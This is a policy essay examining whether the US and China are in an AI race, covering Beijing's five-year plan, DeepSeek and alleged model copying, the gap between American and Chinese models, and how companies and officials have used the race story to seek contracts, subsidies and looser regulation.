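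The Pentagon's budget request for AI is small, but it rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. (These figures cover less than the $5 billion estimate that Scharre used, so the two aren't directly comparable.) That is growth of about 31 percent a year, well above the 10 percent that Wallace took as the sign of an arms race. But Wallace's threshold applies to a country's whole military budget, and AI is only 1 percent of that, so even fast growth in AI spending barely changes the total. On that definition, Scharre is still right. The definition may suit battleships better than software, though, because private companies pay for most AI development and armed forces can then buy the result.

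Competition over AI can matter even if it fails the test for an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares AI with industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and 6 percent in 1900. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. Countries that industrialised late suffered greatly, even though the Industrial Revolution had no finish line. That history is evidence against Arbel and Tokson's claim that a temporary lead brings only minimal rewards, at least if AI turns out to be as important as steam power.

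Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, expects neither country to win because each is strong in different things. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, a 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, he predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", a lasting balance between two unequal powers. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which he wrote with Mitre in July 2025, counts at least five separate races, including those to innovate, to use AI in national security, to use it in the economy, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world adopts.

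By Kahl's figures, American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent, which lets the Americans train larger models and serve more customers. Chinese firms could lead in spreading slightly less advanced but cheaper models abroad, and in putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl thinks this outcome is more likely because the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, then its second most powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

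China is strong in robotics but still has technical gaps. Graylin says the country accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. TIME's *China Dominates the Physical AI Race* counts more than 150 Chinese start-ups making humanoid robots in 2025, but adds that many of the robots cannot reliably do skilled work and that China still imports some high-end parts, such as advanced servo motors.

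Kahl's forecast depends on his view that an edge in one area does not automatically carry over to the others. Many people in San Francisco think it will. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom Roggeveen quotes, recalls someone at a party there telling him not to worry about the future of manufacturing, because AI would solve it. If that is true, the country with the best models will soon have the best factories too, and the balance Kahl describes will be brief. If AI can have that effect only after people build power stations and reorganise companies, China's advantages may matter as much as America's. Wang leans towards the second view. He doubts that an American breakthrough would bring a decisive strategic advantage, because Chinese labs are close enough to follow it, so the advantage would have to be decisive immediately.

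### What Beijing has put in writing

"China is racing" can mean that Chinese companies and officials compete hard in AI, that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, or that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first to dominate the United States. People often cite evidence for the weaker claims as if it proved the strongest one.

The Chinese government's main plan for AI, the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), urges nearly every industry to adopt AI over the following decade. According to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, the targets are more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, more than 90 percent by 2030, and an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035. The State Council also wants more research, data, computing power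 and skilled people. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the initiative.

In the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the Chinese legislature passed in March 2026, the government undertakes to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that this is the first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since Washington restricted advanced chips, so it is a good guide to how Beijing has reacted.

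People disagree about how much to read into this. A forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reports the sentence as a declaration, but complains that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The Chinese term is also weaker than the English one. Transformer translates it more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that can replace people at most mental work. "Explore development paths" is also a modest commitment, with no date or preferred method.

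The rest of the plan points mostly towards adoption. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the section on industry opens with a chapter on upgrading traditional industries. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that the draft made AI+ a top national priority and stressed safe and orderly development. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology and puts practical uses ahead of frontier work. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, called the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI in Its New Five-Year Plan* (2026).

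MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, wrote before the plan passed that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology and would bet heavily on it. But a government can want very badly to lead the world in an industry, as China did with electric cars, without expecting that industry to produce a superweapon.

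A government with a secret AGI programme would not announce it in a five-year plan, so Beijing's actions on chips are more informative than its published plans. American labs think building AGI takes an enormous concentration of computing power, and Transformer found no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralise the country's supply. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing made Chinese companies get approval before buying it. Graylin reports that, as of spring 2026, remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Nvidia had sold none.

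A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would rule the world would presumably want every good chip it could get. China's behaviour makes more sense if its leaders expect a long competition and will accept slower progress at their AI labs for a few years in return for a domestic chip industry.

### Is the race to AGI an American one?

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

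He finds it plausible that AI will reach a point past which the leader can hold or extend its lead indefinitely. Passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* list this among the assumptions behind the strongest version of the race, along with AI's ability to speed up AI research. But he denies that China is acting on the belief that such a lead is possible.

He also explains how a country could end up racing even if most of its leaders never came to believe this. Some people will push their government to win the race to AGI because they expect superintelligence. Others will consider superintelligence a fantasy until much later, but will support many of the same measures because they want to stay ahead in an important ordinary technology. The same could happen in China, so the absence of AGI believers at the top of its government is less reassuring than it seems.

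In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, write that most of the influential policy advisers in China doubt AGI is imminent. These advisers see current methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough. The top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they want it. They want AI to bring growth that does not depend on cheap exports. In 2024, Chinese labs produced models that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke judged equal to the best Western ones. Afterward, the government put more effort into adoption, and the two saw no sign of a Manhattan Project.

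Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. The dominant view in Washington and Silicon Valley is that the way to build it is by training ever larger language models on ever more chips. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, think that real AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Transformer that Americans have a heroic story about one lab ushering in a new era, which he doesn't see in most Chinese discussion.

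Spending also fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. Private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*. Graylin says American technology firms plan more than $800 billion a year in capital spending on AI for 2025 to 2027, and that China's build-out is a fraction of that size. Transformer reports that Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu, one of China's leading labs, raised about $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock market listing.

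But low spending is weak evidence about what anyone wants. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale would make no sense for them. If scarcity is the main reason they are not racing to AGI, they might start once they had more chips. Someone who supports export controls could accept nearly every fact in Ó hÉigeartaigh's case and say that the controls are working. His best answer is that China did not rush to buy H200 chips when the US loosened the controls a little.

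By similar standards, the American government has not clearly been racing to AGI either. Rendall and colleagues point to its repeated loosening of chip controls and see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Krishnan, the White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* argued that the world was not yet in a race to AGI, although the rhetoric had moved towards one and some people believed it had begun.

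### Evidence that China is racing too

Several heads of Chinese companies, including those of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in 2025 that AGI was now the company's primary objective. The claim that only American companies are racing is too strong. Alibaba has far more money than a start-up. American labs were also private companies with unusual ambitions before Washington took much interest in them.

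The Chinese state has also acted to fund and protect AI. *The three main doctrines* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, for AI and robotics. It also cites a Reuters report that the authorities had told Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that they might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. The warning suggests that officials think their researchers know something worth protecting. Officials might think the same about any valuable commercial industry, but the warning is a small step towards the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues did not find.

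China's military plans are more explicit. According to Janes, a defence publication, the new five-year plan prioritises the armed forces' move to "intelligentised" warfare, emphasising AI, autonomous systems and networked information. The Wire China's *Why Washington Needs a Robotics Strategy* (2026) says that Chinese officers drew lessons from the war in Ukraine about the value of large numbers of cheap unmanned machines. They are experimenting with drone swarms, uncrewed ships and autonomous submarines, and the country's dominance of the commercial drone market should make these easier to produce in bulk. This is strong evidence for the NSCAI's kind of race, in which armed forces compete to adopt AI. It is little evidence either way about AGI, because a drone can find a ship without being able to do most human mental work.

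### DeepSeek and the copying of American models

DeepSeek's R1 did more than any policy document to convince Americans that China was in the race. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said at once that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

R1 is good evidence that a Chinese company could nearly match the leading American labs, but much weaker evidence of a state-led race. Graylin says neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous. He describes Chinese labs as fierce commercial competitors, mostly trying to survive against each other. But he says the state can still direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, and has recently pushed some to make their models run well on Chinese chips. *U.S.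 Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek itself relied on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American rules.

American companies say that some of this success came from copying. Arbel and Tokson write that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced jokes from GPT-4. They also cite Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train on the outputs. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the congressional commission that had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, reports similar accusations against Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The commission notes that Beijing has pressed labs much less over how they train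 models than over whose chips they use, and it expects DeepSeek to use the same methods again.

Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress. Researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. He says most or all labs train on each other's outputs, including American labs on those of other American labs. Chinese labs are easier to catch because the best American models run on their owners' servers, where the owners can watch for suspicious use. But anyone can download most Chinese models and run them unobserved. Cursor, an American company, presented a coding model as its own, and it later emerged that Cursor had adapted it from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

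Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses of copying and wants tighter laws against them, so its figures deserve some caution. But they are specific, and nobody in this debate seems to deny that the practice is common. The copying shows that Chinese labs are trying hard to keep up. It also supports Arbel and Tokson's point about leaks, since an American lab that improves its model gives its imitators a better one to learn from.

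Chinese labs' practice of giving models away is harder to reconcile with a bid for dominance. A government that wanted sole control of a decisive technology would be unlikely to encourage its companies to publish it, yet Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the World AI Conference in 2026. Jin and colleagues think American policy may have encouraged this openness. Around major US policy events such as new export controls, weekly copying of Chinese-linked language-model projects on GitHub rose by 0.143 copies per project, compared with 0.012 for American-linked ones. The timing does not prove that the controls caused the increase, but the explanation is plausible because a model that developers can download and adapt is more useful to people who fear losing access to foreign systems. The openness may be temporary. Graylin reports that Alibaba is debating whether to keep giving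 models away or to protect its revenue, and ByteDance's popular Doubao chatbot is already closed.

### How far behind is China?

Early critics often said that the race was a fiction because China was too far behind to win it. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* reported that Chinese AI had attracted $2.6 billion of capital in four and a half years, one-seventh of the American total, and that China might be too far behind in AGI to catch up in time. The patent comparisons and model counts in He and Heeks's review also suggested that China was behind. These figures no longer describe the gap between the two countries.

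By March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Caixin. That spring, Graylin wrote that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three months, while the US was tightening its chip controls. In April, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Kahl thinks the difference between the two countries' models is already marginal for many everyday tasks, such as summarising documents and writing routine code.

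American companies still make the strongest public models, but the best Chinese ones are only some months behind. Graylin says that the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year in 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. Jin and colleagues cite Moonshot's more recent Kimi K3 as a sign of how prominent Chinese open models have become despite the chip controls. Wang's description from late 2025 still fits. China is behind, "but not by years", and its labs are sometimes a bit closer and sometimes a bit further away.

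Any such estimate depends on what one measures. By Kahl's figures, American firms have seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones, a much larger lead than a few months' difference between models would suggest. Lewis, in CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, says the American private sector has twice as many AI researchers. This is consistent with Graylin's figure for people born and educated in China, because many of them work in the United States. Comparisons of public models also miss whatever the labs hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Graylin thinks that advantage was brief, since new benchmarks showed OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performing as well in cybersecurity.

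A narrow gap weakens the old argument that China is too far behind to matter. It means China could quickly follow an American breakthrough, whatever it had been aiming for, but it does not show that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. For Sacks, who is worried about customers, and the NSCAI, which was worried about armed forces, there is a race as long as China competes hard. Aschenbrenner's argument also requires that the Chinese government will mobilise for superintelligence once it sees what AGI is worth, which nobody can rule out. The clearest warning signs would be Beijing pooling the country's chips in one project, buying every foreign chip it could, and telling its labs to stop publishing their best work.

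## Who has promoted the race story, and what have they gained?

American technology executives warned Washington about a Chinese drive for AGI years before anyone had good evidence of one, and they often asked for something at the same time. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the fullest attempt to trace this history. It examines technology actors as "power brokers" in the US-China race. Liu's article for Transformer takes much of its material from the study.

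Liu draws on newspaper advertisements, company submissions, testimony to Congress, contracts, grants, job histories and interviews with specialists on China. These are good evidence of who told the story and what they wanted, but weaker evidence that U.S. officials acted because of them, since the officials had reasons of their own.

In Liu's account, the story took hold after China published its AI plan in 2017. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. Facebook soon used the story to argue against proposed rules, and defence companies used it to seek a larger role for AI in the armed forces.

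Under President Biden, the story became an argument for containing China. His administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, senior officials increasingly worried that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. Trump's officials kept the story in 2025 but drew nearly the opposite conclusions. They wanted fewer rules at home and as many exports of American technology as possible.

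Liu accepts that some promoters are true believers with legitimate concerns, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. Liu also discloses a conflict of interest involving Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the article names among the story's promoters. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist.

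### Altman's pitch in 2017

One of the earliest examples dates from 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Most claims about an AI race are vague about what China is doing. Altman's is easier to judge because it was about a particular programme, and nine years later specialists on Chinese AI policy still see no sign of such a programme. Altman may have believed a rumour, and one official's opinion does not establish what he knew. His pitch does not seem to have worked. Liu reports no government money resulting from it, and OpenAI raised its billions from investors such as Microsoft.

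### Selling AI to the Pentagon

Defence companies had more success. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which supplies AI systems to armed forces, has argued that either America will own AI or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He added that whichever country brings new technology into its forces fastest "wins". Both companies wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI.

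Wang's figure could be right only for government spending, because private investment in AI has been several times larger in the United States than in China. Scale wanted to increase government spending.

The companies had allies in government. In 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military. Two years later the NSCAI recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with commercial suppliers. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled by 2024, but it was still well short of what the commission wanted.

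Liu reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period and that Scale received a $249 million deal in 2022. Wang testified in July 2023, after Scale had its deal, so the testimony cannot explain it. The $10 billion is the most the US Army can spend under a ten-year agreement that it announced in August 2025, not money Palantir has received. It also isn't all new business, because the agreement absorbed dozens of existing contracts. Both companies have profited from the military's interest in AI, but they were already suppliers when they gave some of their best-known warnings.

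Wang kept making the argument after the change of government. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he told the new president in a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Michael Kratsios, one of the people Trump chose to run AI policy, had been a managing director at Scale.

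### How a company becomes a strategic asset

A company can gain more than contracts from the race story. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) argues that race rhetoric leads governments to see companies as "strategic national assets" as well as sellers of commercial products.

If AI decides which country is more powerful, and only a few companies can build the best systems, the country needs those companies to do well. Subsidising them would then seem to strengthen national defence, and breaking one up would seem to weaken it. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a news photographer captured, describe American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and warn that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

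AI Now also describes how this view gained institutional support. The NSCAI, a temporary commission that answered to Congress, closed in October 2021. That same month its former chair, Eric Schmidt, and his colleague Ylli Bajraktari started a successor with the same stated goals, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). It is a lasting organisation that answers to its private funders, and they based it on a Cold War project that the Rockefellers had begun in 1956. The SCSP has called technology platforms "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore".

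However, the NSCAI also said things that large technology companies did not want to hear. Its final report called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness. A few big firms were hiring talent away from start-ups and the government, and the cost of computing was making it hard for new companies to grow.

AI Now grants this, but argues that the remedies would have helped the same big firms. Its main example is the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared data and computing power. Officials presented it as a way to "democratise" AI, but the plan relied on partnerships with private companies. AI Now expected the government to rent computers from the large cloud providers instead of building its own. The programme would then have brought those companies more income, though it was meant to make researchers less dependent on them.

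This example is persuasive, although AI Now was only predicting how the programme would work. Being seen as strategic assets has not always protected companies. In a 2021 order on competition, Biden rejected the idea that the United States should tolerate monopolies at home to resist foreign ones. The Trump administration continued competition cases against Google and Meta.

### From fewer rules to public support

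The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) goes further. It argues that since the mid-2010s, people with industry motives had mostly used the race to resist regulation, and that in the two years before the report they also began using it to win direct investment, subsidies and other government help. AI Now calls this the "AI arms race 2.0".

The change began under Biden, whose officials wanted government agencies to adopt AI widely and companies to build more data centres. They attached some conditions, such as using renewable energy and meeting security requirements. Trump removed many of these conditions and increased government support. By spring 2025, the Department of Energy had identified 16 federal sites where companies could build data centres quickly, and Trump had used data centres' demand for electricity to justify more coal mining.

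AI Now is right that support has grown, but the demands for it were not new, and the main change was in how much the government was willing to give. Altman was already asking for billions in 2017, and the NSCAI wanted a large increase in public spending in 2021. AI Now's 2023 paper listed support for industry as one of the three main uses of the race argument.

In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. AI Now says the programme failed even by its own standards. The episode suggests that American officials can come to believe they are in a race without much prompting from today's AI companies.

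OpenAI made the broadest set of requests in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan. According to Liu, the company's submission mentions China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, have government agencies use more AI, and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. It said Trump's policies could ensure that AI "built on democratic principles" would prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's version.

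China is more relevant to some of these requests than to others. If computing power decides who has the best models, it makes sense to cite China when asking for faster construction. Government use of AI also has some connection to military and economic competition. The copyright request is harder to assess. Chinese developers might gain an advantage if they could train for free on material that American companies had to pay for, but OpenAI would save money from the change even if China had no AI industry.

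The White House plan that July supported fast-tracked infrastructure and more government purchases of AI, two of the three things OpenAI wanted. This does not show that OpenAI's submission caused either. Other companies wanted the same things, and Biden had already ordered agencies in January, two months before the submission, to lease federal land for AI data centres.

AI Now found that other companies also adopted the language of national security. OpenAI changed its rules to permit military uses of its tools. Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security work in November 2024. Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, despite years of employee protests against such work. These companies could now sell to a customer some of them had previously avoided.

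### What the government has provided

In *The Big AI State*, a 2026 policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Brian Chen argues that deregulation is only part of Trump's AI policy. The government has also made it less risky to build data centres, promoted American AI abroad, and bought shares in companies it considers important to national security.

Three of Trump's orders encourage agencies to speed up construction by exempting data centres, coal projects and nuclear projects from the environmental analysis that federal law normally requires. The Department of Energy has selected sites in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky for AI data centres. Trump also told the Commerce Department to support qualifying projects with loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what they produce.

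In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, which it said would "lower the effective cost of capital". It also pointed to federal loan programmes that could help pay for power lines. When Chen wrote, the White House had not yet announced what financial help it would give, so OpenAI had asked for this support but not received it.

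Some of the help is less visible. Exempting computer equipment from Trump's tariffs cost the government an estimated $19 billion in 2025. Congress also restored a tax rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of certain investments immediately. Chen counts both as support for AI, but businesses in many industries can use the tax rule. AI companies benefit more than most because they are buying so much equipment, which does not make the rule a product of the race story.

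The export programme is more closely connected to the race. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to promote packages of American chips, models and applications in other countries, to reduce the world's dependence on technology from America's adversaries. The government can offer foreign projects loans, investment and insurance. Dean Ball, the main author of the White House AI plan, has said that the programme's primary purpose is to help build AI data centres abroad.

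The benefits to particular companies can be large. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy leading American chips. Less than a week later, OpenAI announced a data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi that would use a gigawatt of power.

In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of Intel, a struggling American chipmaker. Chen complains that public support for data centres makes taxpayers share the risk but not the reward. The Intel deal differs because taxpayers will gain if the shares rise.

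Chen attributes these policies to both geopolitical and commercial interests, and the government also has an economic interest. In September 2025 the economist Jason Furman calculated that, without investment in data centres and information technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of the year. That figure probably exaggerates how much the economy depends on AI, because most of the money spent on building data centres goes on imports. Furman estimated in November 2026 that building them had so far added about 0.3 percent to American GDP. But a president who believes that AI spending is keeping the economy growing has a reason to support it whatever China does.

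### Nvidia and Anthropic want opposite policies

Companies that agree there is a race can still want opposite policies from the government. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic wants tighter controls to keep China from building very powerful AI first.

Nvidia and Anthropic each take a position that fits their business. O'Byrne (2026) reports in *But China?* that data centres drove about 90 percent of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in fiscal 2026. Every country that buys chips is a potential customer. Jin and colleagues report that Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock because of a licensing requirement for the H20, a chip designed for China. Anthropic sells access to models, and export controls keep its Chinese competitors short of chips.

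AI Now calls the race story a "double-edged sword" because chip and data-centre companies such as Nvidia and Oracle benefit when the government treats AI as a national priority, but lose customers when it treats China as an enemy. Nvidia has responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should be able to produce its own AI. This gives many more governments a reason to buy chips, and makes Nvidia less dependent on a few large American cloud companies.

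Other companies are harder to classify. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed stronger export controls, but Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, supports the existing chip controls. Companies that build data centres might gain from a ban on chip sales to China if it left more chips for them, but they also want to sell their own services worldwide.

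Phenomenal World (2025) suggests that commercial interests helped break Washington's earlier consensus that national security should come before selling key technology to rivals. In its account, American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under export controls and began to look abroad. The controls may also have encouraged Chinese innovation as much as they contained it, which gave critics an argument that did not depend on Nvidia's profits.

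Neither company has got everything it wants. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a May 2026 Reuters report that Washington had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies. But the buyers also needed Beijing's approval. In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls by restricting China's access to data centres overseas, according to The Straits Times' *The chip war's next battleground* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and predicts a policy in between.

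Companies are split over chip exports to China, so it is hard to treat the race story as a single campaign by "the industry". If Washington allows more chip sales to China, Nvidia gains and Anthropic loses, and both sides can argue that their preferred policy helps America win. Companies agree more on wanting land, electricity and government customers, and the race story has probably helped them most in getting these.

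### Officials and funders

Several of Trump's officials came from the businesses that gain from his AI policies. Liu describes Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official responsible for economic growth and energy, has advised Karp at Palantir. Vice President JD Vance worked for the investor Peter Thiel, who later gave $15 million to support Vance's Senate campaign.

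Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally. Each donation was less than half a percent of the $239 million the fund raised. The donors also disagree about chips and compete with each other, so the money is poor evidence that any one of them bought a policy. The officials' careers are more informative, because they show whose view of the technology the president was likely to hear.

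Leopold Aschenbrenner was already starting an investment firm when he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and he discussed the firm in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released at the same time. According to Liu, Aschenbrenner's fund, also called Situational Awareness, manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The essay called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power, so the fund would profit if governments and companies took his advice, or if his forecasts were simply right.

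Many politicians with no obvious commercial stake have promoted the race story. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", as Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder (2026) report in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives examples from both parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". In his farewell address, Biden warned about AI's dangers and insisted in the same passage that America must lead its development.

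Politicians can also gain without owning shares. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. A senator who wants money for research, or a factory in their state, has a reason to describe it as part of a race.

Commercial motives are hardest to attribute to the people behind the October 2022 chip controls. Liu, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, traces much of the work to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the NSCAI, and Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who both became technology advisers in Biden's White House. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, describes how a concern in 2021 and 2022 with preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI turned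 into a concern with China in particular.

Open Philanthropy, whose money comes largely from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded CSET and the think tank RAND. It also funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Its stated focus was global catastrophic risk. AI Now gives little weight to the distinction between this group and the industry. It argues that warnings about all-powerful AI make the companies that build it seem more important and encourage the idea that the United States must keep the technology from China.

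The group also had some links to AI companies. Open Philanthropy, whose former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025, had given OpenAI $30 million. Chhabra also later joined Anthropic and defended chip controls before the Senate. But he was a government official when he and his colleagues drew up the controls, and the policy cut American chipmakers off from some of their best customers.

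## Has the race argument been used to block regulation?

Technology companies and their allies have cited competition with China to oppose privacy rules, antitrust bills and AI safety laws since at least 2018, and many of those proposals failed. It is much harder to show that the China argument defeated them, because each also had other opponents. In 2025, when the argument had more official support than ever, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that industry lobbyists had used it to defend.

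### Facebook in 2018 and 2019

The best-known early example is Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The AI Now Institute says he warned that consent requirements for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

The U.S. Senate transcript is milder. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help and which would not, and Zuckerberg listed three principles: explain data use simply, give people control, and leave room for innovation. On the third, he supported "special consent for sensitive features like face recognition", but said American companies still had to be able to innovate or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. A few minutes later, he told another senator that Facebook would apply Europe's consent rules for such features around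 the world, whatever Congress did. He used China to argue for a limit on future laws, but he didn't oppose a particular bill, and he accepted the consent requirement that critics say he was resisting.

Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, used the argument more directly in May 2019, a week after co-founder Chris Hughes called for the government to break up the company. She told CNBC that people also worried about the power of Chinese companies, and that "those companies are not going to be broken up" (Firstpost, 2019).

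The Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook the following year anyway, seeking to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta, as the company is now called, won in November 2025, partly because the judge found that it competed with TikTok, which has a Chinese owner. Chinese competition did help the company, but as evidence about its market rather than as a national security argument.

### The antitrust bills of 2021

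In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved a set of bills aimed at Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred them from favouring their own products and required them to let other companies connect to their systems. Apple, for instance, would have had to allow other firms' payment systems. The ACCESS Act would have made it easier for users to take their data elsewhere. A third bill would have severely restricted the companies' acquisitions, and a fourth could have forced them to sell parts of their businesses.

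The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include all four companies, replied that September with *National Security Issues Posed by House Antitrust Bills*, a paper it had commissioned from a law firm. The paper makes six objections. The most specific is that Chinese companies could use the access rules to demand entry to American systems and data. The paper also warns that the limits on acquisitions would bind only American giants, so a foreign rival could buy a start-up that Google could not. It adds that smaller platforms would be worse at spotting hackers and foreign propaganda. Its broadest claim is that the reach of American platforms is an advantage in a "technological arms race with China".

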